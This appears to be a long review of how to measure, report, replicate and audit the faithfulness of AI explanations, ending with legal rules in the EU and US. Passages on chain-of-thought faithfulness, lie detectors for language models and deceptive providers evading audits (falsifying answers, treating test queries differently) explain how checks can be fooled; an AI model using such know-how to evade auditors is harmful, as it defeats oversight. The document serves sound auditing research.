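- Normalisation: dividing the Shapley values (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) by 7 makes them add up to 1. This doesn't affect the deletion score, which uses only their order, but it raises infidelity from 1.125 to 2.96 when the test removes one feature at a time.
- Sign: suppose an applicant has a bad repayment history, with a = −1 and the other fields at 1. The score is −1 and the Shapley values are (−4, 1.5, 1.5, 0). Software that ranks signed values removes a last, and the five outputs average −2. Software that ranks absolute values removes a first, which raises the score to 3, and the outputs average 1.
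- Ties: averaging over every order of the tied features gives leave-one-out a deletion score of 0.429, wherever the irrelevant column stands.
- Sample: a score from 100 images has a margin of error about three times as wide as one from 1,000. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness on 1,000 images but robustness on only 100 because of the computing cost.
- Random seeds: fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but only several seeds show how much the score varies.

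When a language model does the scoring, its version and prompt matter too. Young, whose three classifiers disagreed about the same chains of thought, reports these details well. The paper gives the dated version of the Claude judge, and Young released the prompts and every classifier's verdict on every case, so anyone can investigate why the keyword detector's overall rate doesn't match its rates by hint type. Young also reports that one panel of judges saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought. Those judges could miss an acknowledgment in a longer text, so a team that repeated the scoring without the limit might get a different result.

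Young's confidence intervals show why such details matter. The 95% interval is 81.9% to 83.3% for the most lenient classifier and 68.8% to 70.6% for the strictest. Each interval accounts for chance variation between cases but not for the choice of classifier, which changed the result by 12.9 points.

### What toolkits settle and what they leave open

Many of these differences would disappear if everyone ran the same code. Several toolkits offer ready-made metrics, but their results don't always agree. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) calculated infidelity for one MNIST image with the metric's original code and three toolkits, each with its default settings.

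| Code | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The values for saliency differ by a factor of more than 500,000, which Le and colleagues attribute to the toolkits' default perturbations. All four programs rank the methods in the same order, and Le and colleagues conclude that comparisons within one toolkit are still valuable. Those comparisons are valuable only if the settings stay the same, since changing the settings within a single study caused the reversals on MNIST and the chest X-rays.

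Quantus is among the most comprehensive toolkits, with over 30 metrics according to Schiller and colleagues. Its developers warn in the *User guidelines* that the metrics' inventors have not checked the toolkit's implementations. The developers often had to write these without the original code, and sometimes without a mathematical definition or a list of settings. They advise users to test how the settings affect the outcome and to include a random explanation as a control.

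Other toolkits and benchmarks fix different parts of an evaluation.

| | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | The code for each metric | Model, data, replacement value, normalisation, use of signs |
| OpenXAI | Tabular datasets, metrics and a public leaderboard | Whether scores are correct, since developers submit their own |
| XAI-Units | Synthetic data and networks with weights set by hand | Whether results carry over to trained networks |
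| MIB | Tasks, models and the input that supplies replacement values | Results for other tasks and replacement values |

Toolkits make a result much easier to reproduce, but they don't help to replicate it. If the code contains a mistake, every team that uses it will get the same wrong answer. Le and colleagues also found large gaps in coverage. The 17 toolkits they examined had 86 metrics between them, but none for five of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties.

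### What happened when other teams tried

The clearest failure concerns LICO, a way of training image classifiers with help from text labels. Its developers had reported better heat maps and higher accuracy. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) found in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* that the published code lacked the training loop and part of the training objective, and that other parts did not match the LICO paper. They wrote the missing code, including the insertion and deletion metrics. They emailed LICO's developers for more than four weeks but never received a written reply.

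Fletcher and colleagues then compared classifiers trained with and without LICO, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. LICO did worse in 9 of 11 comparisons and slightly lowered accuracy on all four datasets. They conclude only that nobody can reproduce the LICO paper from the existing materials. This caution is sensible because their code may differ from the original and their ImageNet test used one training run on a fifth of the data.

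Two teams had more success reproducing results for Faithful Vision Transformers, a method that adds noise to an image and cleans it with another network before classifying it. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, broadly confirmed that this makes heat maps more robust to deliberate attacks. For one test, they used 4,000 of the 50,000 images to save computing time. Changlani et al. (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, also ran into difficulties but found that the main claims held.

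Kurek and colleagues also checked two theorems and could not verify either as originally stated. They found a counterexample to one. They object that the formal definition of "faithful" is mainly about stability. It requires the most important parts of the heat map and the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method makes explanations robust, but not that it makes them faithful.

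In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed that SLICE, a modified version of LIME, was more consistent than LIME. But they disputed SLICE's advantage in fidelity, because LIME's explanations often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects. That overlap measures plausibility, so it is weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

Sometimes another team can't get the original model. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning left the smallest share of answers unchanged in a model with 13 billion parameters, which they took as a sign of greater faithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, could not get the full range of model sizes, so they tested three families of open models. One family showed a similar pattern, with the lowest share at 1 billion parameters.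 In another, the share already seemed to be rising at 7 billion.

They suspected that small models often keep their answer because they favour a particular letter. To correct for this, they calculated

normalised score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged when the options are shuffled

After this correction, small models looked much more faithful compared with large ones. The score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² of 0.74, up from 0.025), so Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measures faithfulness.

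But their correction probably creates some of that correlation. Suppose one model always answers "A" and another is always right, so neither changes its answer when it reasons. After a random shuffle of four options, the first model gives the same letter every time and the second does so a quarter of the time. Their normalised scores are 1 and 4, so the accurate model looks four times as unfaithful. The experiment shows that the turning point at 13 billion parameters is not universal, but is weaker evidence against the original metric.

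Saved outputs would let others recompute a result even when they can't run the model. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) mentions a failed attempt to replicate one system that explains its answers about images. The system's developers could not provide its outputs.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for any study that introduces a metric. It has four sections:

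1. Identity gives the metric's name, the properties it measures and which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation it belongs to.
2. Scope and context covers the type of model and data, and whether the explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model. It also lists every assumption, such as independent features or a meaningful replacement value.
3. Implementation and validation links to the code and summarises tests of the metric's sensitivity and stability. It also describes the gaming risk, meaning how a method could score well without improving the property, and the known failures.
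4. Relationships and limitations lists other metrics for the same property and where they disagree. Researchers also state which property takes priority in a conflict, and when not to use the metric.

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in a card for the deletion metric. Under "gaming risk", they warn that a method could choose pixels whose removal makes the image look so unnatural that the model's confidence drops sharply. Under "known failures", they list correlated features, because when one is deleted the model may use another that remains, as the credit formula does with its two income records.

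The example also shows that the card needs a field for whether higher or lower scores are better. Without one, a reader could easily rank the methods backwards. The example describes the first problem as a way to get a high score and the second as a cause of artificially low scores. In Petsiuk and colleagues' version, whose code the card links to, a rapid collapse gives a low score, and lower is better.

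Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that workshops try the card first and that conferences later add it to their reproducibility checklists. They don't name any venue that has adopted it.

### A report for a single result

The card documents a metric, so every study that uses that metric can use the same card. Each result needs its own report, with enough detail for another team to obtain the same numbers. The example below compares leave-one-out with Shapley values for five invented applicants.

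| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Removing the features an explanation ranks highest makes the credit score fall quickly |
| Model | f = 4a + 3·max(b, c) + 0·d (for a neural network: exact version and a checksum of the weights) |
| Data | The five applicants listed below, with none excluded |
| Explanations | Leave-one-out and exact Shapley values; replacement value 0; signed; not normalised |
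| Metric | Deletion: mean of the five outputs, divided by the original score; lower is better |
| Metric settings | Replacement value 0; one feature per step; average over all orders of tied features |
| Code and seeds | Exact arithmetic from the formula, with no random draws (otherwise: code, software versions and all seeds) |
| Control | Average score of all 24 possible rankings |
| Means | Shapley 0.374, leave-one-out 0.430, control 0.566 |
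| Paired comparison | Leave-one-out is worse by 0.056 on average (95% t-interval 0.005 to 0.107) |
| Other settings tried | Breaking ties by column order: difference of 0.003 with d as the last column, 0.083 with d as the second |
| Known failures | Duplicate features can hide an effect; the test ignores the sizes of the attributions |
| Not tested | Other replacement values |

The raw scores let readers check the summary:

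| Records (a, b, c, d) | Credit score | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 7 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| (1, 2, 2, 1) | 10 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 11 | 0.309 | 0.345 | 0.545 |
| (1, 3, 3, 1) | 13 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.615 |

The comparison is paired because both explanations cover the same applicants, some of whom get higher deletion scores with either method. Treating the two columns as separate groups would give an interval from about −0.09 to 0.20, and the difference would no longer be clear. Readers could calculate the narrower paired interval only if the report listed each applicant's scores.

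The row for other settings matters more than the interval in this example. If the software breaks ties by column order and d is the last column, the advantage of Shapley values almost disappears. An interval based on five applicants is fragile, and would be meaningless if the evaluator had picked those applicants after seeing their scores.

### Preregistration and cost

Preregistration helps prevent evaluators from picking favourable cases or settings. It means publishing the metric, settings, sample and planned analysis before collecting results, as Senoner and colleagues did for their experiments with factory workers and radiologists. Preregistration is less effective for automated metrics because they are easier to run in secret beforehand than an experiment with people. An evaluator could try all 18 settings of a deletion test and then preregister the most favourable one. The plan is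 more convincing if the evaluator tests images that were collected after it was published, or that someone else withheld until then.

Filling in a report takes much less time than the experiment, but running extra settings can require a lot of computation. Wickstrøm and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images for this reason. Replications that involve training require more computation, and Fletcher and colleagues estimate that theirs used 205 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Other checks are cheap; Young paid $48.99 to have Claude judge all 10,276 cases, about half a cent each.

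A team with a small budget can run every acceptable setting on a random sample of cases and use the full dataset only for the main setting. It should also save the model's output after every deletion step. Other researchers can then recalculate the areas, averages and intervals without access to the model, although they would need it to test a different replacement value.

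## How could an auditor check results without trusting the provider?

A complete report lets other teams recalculate a result, but only if its author was honest. The provider, the organisation that supplies the model and its explanations, often has a stake in what those explanations show. For example, a lender that refuses someone credit has to explain the refusal to the person most likely to challenge it. The lender could choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, or send one that did not come from the model that made the decision. An auditor, an independent party that checks the provider's claims, needs a way to detect both.

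### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after a decision can't settle a dispute between a provider and an auditor. They contrast such disputes with cooperative work such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

Bordt and colleagues start from the premise that a complicated model has no single correct explanation. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. On German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". The lender using the credit formula has the same freedom on a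 small scale. If it does not want to discuss its income records, it can use leave-one-out and report (4, 0, 0, 0), with no error in the calculation.

They add that anyone checking whether explanations match a model must be able to query the model. An examiner who can query it can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups, and so doesn't need the explanations.

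This last point is right for an auditor who is looking for discrimination, but applicants act on the explanations they receive, so someone has to check those too. *XAudit* (2022) also found that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments, although it left incorrect explanations to future work. The lack of a single correct explanation is a harder problem, because technical remedies can show that a lender computed the explanation it promised but can't show whether that was the right explanation to promise.

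### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code and documentation. For explanations, a level between black-box and white-box is also useful, where the auditor has the explanation method and its settings as well as the inputs and outputs.

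| The auditor has | What the auditor can verify | Metrics the auditor can run |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the explanations fit the outputs the provider returns | Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity, ROAD, stability under small input changes, simulatability, hint tests |
| Queries, plus the explanation method and its settings | Whether the provider followed its stated method, if that method needs only outputs (leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP) | All of the above, plus variation between random seeds and rankings across all acceptable settings |
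| Full access to the weights | Whether any explanation, including a gradient, matches on recomputation | All of the above, plus weight randomisation, edits to the chain of thought, circuit faithfulness and interventions on internal features |

ROAR and tests of stability under retraining also need the training data. Even the query-based metrics need the model's numerical score, because a plain "approve" or "refuse" shows only where the decision flips.

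*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, and that results obtained this way are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider handles the auditor's queries the same way it handles its customers' queries, and an auditor can tell little about this from outputs alone.

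Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to recognise when a developer had reported a model's answer to a different input. They used 1,500 small classifiers and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With only yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, and access to the hidden layers added about another 0.11. An auditor who has the weights doesn't need a detector, because they can run the model on the input to get the true answer.

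Lie detectors may also be unreliable for checking a language model's account of itself. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by four large models. Detectors with access to the models' internal activity and plenty of data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

Applicants who pool their notices can check even less than an auditor who can send queries, because they can't choose the inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many records such an audit needs. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within a region, such as "applicants with incomes and repayment histories in this range are refused". Checking the rule requires other applicants from the same region, so the number of records needed is roughly inversely proportional to the region's share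 of applicants. If the region contains one in 10,000 applicants, finding ten to check the rule against takes about 100,000 records.

The region an explanation covers can become tiny when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is less than one person in a billion.

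The result does not apply to Shapley values, which don't specify a region. It also hinders auditors much less if they can submit invented applicants, because they can place all of them inside the region, although some of these applicants may be unrealistic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the most advanced models as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to allow white-box access without releasing the weights, such as running the auditor's code on the provider's servers or giving auditors a secure room on the provider's premises.

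### Committing to a model and settings in advance

A cryptographic commitment prevents a provider from changing its model or explanation method after the fact. A simple version works like this:

1. The provider fixes the weights, the explanation method and every setting, including replacement values and reference data, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts all of this through a one-way function, which produces a short string, and publishes the string.
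3. At the audit, it shows the auditor the original material. The auditor applies the same function and checks that the string matches.

Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the provider can't feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. So if the lender used leave-one-out for one applicant and Shapley values for the next, the auditor would now find out.

The provider can still commit to leave-one-out for everyone in order to hide the income records. But it then makes one choice that the auditor can see and others can dispute, instead of thousands of private ones. This partly addresses Bordt and colleagues' worry that providers can pick a convenient explanation without anyone noticing.

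The commitment does not show that the committed model makes the real decisions, so the lender should also commit regularly to a log of its decisions and explanations. Applicants can then check that the log contains the notice they received, and an auditor can check that the committed model produces the logged decisions.

### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor with the committed model can recompute explanations from the log and compare them with those the lender sent. Checking all of them may take too long, but a random sample can limit how many are wrong. If a share p of all explanations would fail to match, the probability that n randomly chosen ones all match is

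probability of no mismatch = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. If at least 5% of the explanations were wrong, a clean sample of 59 would therefore occur less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds 59 matches out of 59 can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below 5%. Stricter limits need larger samples:

| Mismatch rate to rule out | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
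|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers apply only if every explanation in the sample matches. An auditor who decides beforehand to allow one mismatch needs 93 explanations instead of 59 to rule out a mismatch rate of 5%.

The calculation also requires that the lender could not predict the sample. The lender must commit to its log first, and the auditor must then draw the sample at random. If the lender knew in advance which 59 explanations the auditor would check, 59 matches would not be evidence about the rest.

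A sample of 59 with no mismatches can still miss many false explanations. A lender with 100 false explanations among 10,000 would pass 55% of the time. The false explanations may also all concern the people who most need the truth. Suppose the lender refuses 4% of applicants and every refusal notice is false. A sample of 59 from all decisions would include no refusals 9% of the time, and the auditor's statement that the mismatch rate is below 5% would still be correct. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of refusals.

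If the explanation method is random, the auditor must also decide how close a rerun has to be to count as a match. If the lender estimates Shapley values from 100 random orders, the attribution of b has a standard error of 0.15, so a rerun typically differs by about 0.21 even when the lender is honest. If the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.42, an honest lender fails each check about 5% of the time and passes all 59 checks only about 5% of the time.

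An auditor can reproduce the lender's result by using the same random seed, but a lender that chooses its own seed could try several and keep the most convenient result. The seed should therefore depend on a number that the lender can't control.

### Keeping the test cases secret

A faithfulness test needs outputs that aren't in the log, such as the score of an applicant without a repayment history. A provider that recognises the test cases could answer them differently from ordinary requests. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a protocol that hides which cases the auditor uses:

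1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider computes the model's answers for all of them and commits to the resulting table.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and reads those answers through private information retrieval. This cryptographic technique prevents the provider from learning which entries the auditor reads, and the auditor from learning the others.
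4. The auditor calculates the metric from the retrieved answers.

Reading an entry took about 0.12 seconds with a one-gibibyte table and 3.6 seconds with an eight-gibibyte table. The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. The chance that at least one of these cases exposes a false answer can be calculated with the same formula used for sampling, adjusted for cases the provider recognises.

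Godinot and colleagues applied the protocol to fairness, measured as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. For one of their datasets, COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, they considered a provider that wants to hide half of the gap between racial groups from an auditor with 50 known answers. They calculated that hiding the test cases raises the probability of detection from 68% to 90%.

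The improvement is probably smaller, because the 90% figure assumes that the provider falsifies 156 of 2,778 answers, enough to remove the gap entirely. The theorem behind that figure gives a number of false answers that is sufficient for passing reliably, but a provider might need fewer. A normal approximation suggests that about 94 would give the provider the 80% chance of passing that the experiment assumes. The probability of detection would then be about 75%.

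They did not test the protocol on explanation metrics, but they expect it to extend to any metric for which one can bound the effect of a single answer. A deletion test would need the whole deletion curve for every candidate, which for the credit score means five outputs per applicant instead of one. The provider also knows the full candidate set, so it could treat all the candidates differently from real applicants. The known answers help expose this only if they reflect how the provider treats ordinary customers.

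### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Recomputing an explanation usually requires access that providers are reluctant to give. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that someone performed a calculation correctly on private data without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the idea to LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input:

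1. The provider commits to its weights and to a random number. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant submits their records with a random number of their own. The two numbers together determine the variations, so neither side can choose them.
3. The provider returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
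4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

ExpProof proves that the finished linear fit is close to the best possible one by comparing its error with a lower bound on the error of any fit. It does this because proving every step of the fit would be slow.

Yadav and colleagues tested random forests, which each combined five or six decision trees, and neural networks with two layers of 16 units. They used three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features, and 300 variations per explanation. The table shows the average resource use for the networks. BorderLIME is a version of LIME that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there.

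| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

An applicant could easily check such a proof on a phone. Creating one takes the lender 1.17 minutes, so proofs for 9,000 applicants would take about a week if the lender created them one at a time. The networks also have fewer than 1,000 weights, and rounding those weights for the proof system lowered accuracy by about 1%. The method therefore looks practical for a small credit model but far from practical for a language model with billions of weights.

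Secure hardware can already handle larger models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer that even its operator can't inspect or alter. The provider loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to that exact model, code and data. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

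Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks this way on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect graphics processors with the same protections to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. The test code could also compute a deletion score or check for planted hints. However, everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends only on the cryptography.

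### A correct calculation of an unfaithful explanation

None of these remedies tests whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the lender commits to the method that always credits the irrelevant field d. All 59 explanations in a random sample would match when recomputed, and the lender could supply a valid proof with every notice, even though each notice completely misdescribes the model.

Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof guarantees only that an explanation was calculated correctly, and that a trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and robust to attack. ExpProof also cannot detect whether a developer trained a model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions.

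An auditor therefore has to measure faithfulness too, and can verify the measurement with the same tools. A deletion curve for an applicant with 20 features needs 21 model outputs, whereas LIME needed 300 in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, so proving the deletion score should add little computation. The method that credits d would score no better than the average random ranking, and the lender could not hide this result from the auditor.

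A proof can be valid even when the settings it covers make the score uninformative. With a replacement value of 1, for example, removing features changes nothing for the usual applicant. The method that credits d would then tie with Shapley values, and the proof of its score would be valid. Bordt and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to the choice of method and settings. Cryptography can hold a provider to that choice, but someone other than the provider has to decide whether it suits the explanation's purpose.

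## Who could audit explanation metrics, and against which rules?

Legislators, courts and standards bodies have begun to say what an explanation must achieve. An auditor has to know whether their rules specify a property, a metric to measure it, and a passing threshold. Most of the rules specify a property, but none specifies a metric for explanations with a passing threshold.

### The EU's AI Act

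The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the businesses that use them, to interpret the output. This requirement is closest to comprehensibility, though for the lender's staff rather than the applicant. The provider's instructions must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 has no such requirement for explanations.

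Under Article 86, as amended and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), someone significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording covers clarity and comprehensibility but does not mention faithfulness, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful.

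Articles 13 and 86 apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

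Article 86 may not help anyone in practice yet. The Omnibus also moved a cut-off date in Article 111, so the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A literal reading exempts every private lender's current credit model from Article 86 as well. A court might still apply Article 86 to these models, but a lender would have a serious argument that they are exempt.

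### A refused phone contract

European data protection law already requires more clearly that explanations be faithful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

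The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. This amounts to requiring faithfulness and clarity, but the ruling sets no metric or threshold.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a list that would have been easier to audit. It included the formula, the woman's data and her value for each factor. It also included scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the list and suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

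That suggestion leaves room for misleading answers. For the usual applicant, whose records all equal 1, raising the employer's income record to 2 adds 3 points to the credit score, and so does raising the bank's. A notice could truthfully state both facts, but an applicant who added them up would expect 6 points from raising both records and get only 3. An auditor therefore has to test combinations of changes as well as single ones.

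The ruling also helps with access, because a company that claims trade secrets must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An expert working for the court could therefore examine a model that the applicant cannot. These rights may still change, since a second Omnibus regulation, which would amend the GDPR, was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

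### US credit notices and bank guidance

In the US, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it scored, which is also a requirement of faithfulness. The official interpretation of the rule describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

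These two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 2 points for repayment history and 2 for income. People who just qualified average 4 for history and 3 for income, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in history. All applicants average 4 and 5, so by that comparison the larger shortfall is in income. A notice based on either method would be acceptable. So would one based on any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either, but the interpretation does not specify how to measure similarity or how much is enough. An auditor could calculate how often two methods name the same reasons, but would have to decide what rate is high enough to pass.

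Bank supervisors have separate guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound but does not name any. Banks set their own performance thresholds, which concern the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

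The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a lender that used a language model to write its decisions and reasons. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It adds that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI.

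### What the standards measure

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It offers guidance on choosing methods and has a section of about two pages on evaluating them. The March 2025 draft defines two properties that an evaluator could measure, simulatability and behavioural accuracy. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Neither definition contains a formula or threshold.

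Behavioural accuracy is weaker than faithfulness. If a system uses one of two matching income records, an explanation that names the other can still predict every decision. The draft also allows an explanation to express a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not that information affected the system. A plausible account could therefore count as an explanation under the standard and still fail the test of what was "actually applied".

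*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, states that a system should give reasons, that its users should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and that the system should operate only within its limits. It calls the third principle explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision. It sets no metric for explanation accuracy and describes such metrics as still under development.

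European standards bodies are drafting a standard on transparency, logging and human oversight to support the AI Act. The European Union cited delays to the Act's standards as one reason for the Omnibus.

| Rule or standard | Property | Metric for explanations | Threshold | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Comprehensibility for deployers | None | None | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
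| AI Act, Article 86 | Clarity, comprehensibility | None | None | Binding, but present effect doubtful |
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Faithfulness, clarity | None | None | Binding |
| US credit notices | Faithfulness | None, but two example methods | "Substantially similar" | Binding |
| US bank guidance | None defined | Unspecified "interpretability measures" | None | Not enforceable |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Behavioural accuracy, simulatability (draft) | No formula in the definitions | None in the definitions | Voluntary |
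| NIST principles | Faithfulness, comprehensibility | None | None | Voluntary |

### Five kinds of auditor

An auditor could still measure these properties with existing metrics, provided someone has the standing to choose them. The candidates have different strengths.

| | Independence | Competence | Access | Publication | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validators | Work for the provider | Know the model well | Full | Rare | Falls on the provider |
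| Paid private auditors | Depend on clients for future work | Varies | Set by contract | Client usually decides | Set by contract |
| Accredited laboratories | Accreditor checks impartiality, but clients pay | Accreditor checks it for named tests | Set by contract or law | Usually confidential | Contract, and possible loss of accreditation |
| Public bodies | Not paid for a favourable result | Often need outside experts | Legal powers | Can publish decisions | Courts can review decisions |
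| Researchers with legal access | Usually unpaid by the provider | Strong on methods, weaker on the business | Whatever the law grants | Normal practice | Exposed to lawsuits unless the law protects them |

Internal validation is the cheapest option, and the provider needs it anyway. The Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. But an applicant in a dispute with the lender has little reason to trust the lender's staff, however skilled they are.

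Outside auditors pose a different problem, because a provider that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to another after a bad report. The Omnibus partly separates these roles for some high-risk systems. The European Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for such checks. The provider pays the body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can take the work away if the body does it poorly. This arrangement would also suit audits of explanations.

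It does not cover credit scoring, however. Under the AI Act, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, and the Omnibus lists biometrics, but not credit, among the uses that notified bodies can assess. The Commission's AI Office gained powers including inspecting premises, ordering access to systems and appointing independent auditors. But these apply mainly to systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and to those in very large online platforms. Financial supervisors remain responsible for banks' credit models, so they are the most likely public auditors of the lender in the example. They would probably need to hire experts in explanation metrics.

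Penalties make the evidence more trustworthy. In the text Osborne Clarke reproduce, a company that gives misleading information to a notified body or national authority in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Private auditors and researchers can't threaten a comparable fine. Researchers also have narrower access rights. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to query a lender's model.

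### A precedent for confidential evidence

Outside review can work without legal powers if the provider cooperates. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, using some non-public evidence. METR did not audit explanation metrics, but an auditor of explanations could likewise examine confidential evidence and publish a judgement of it.

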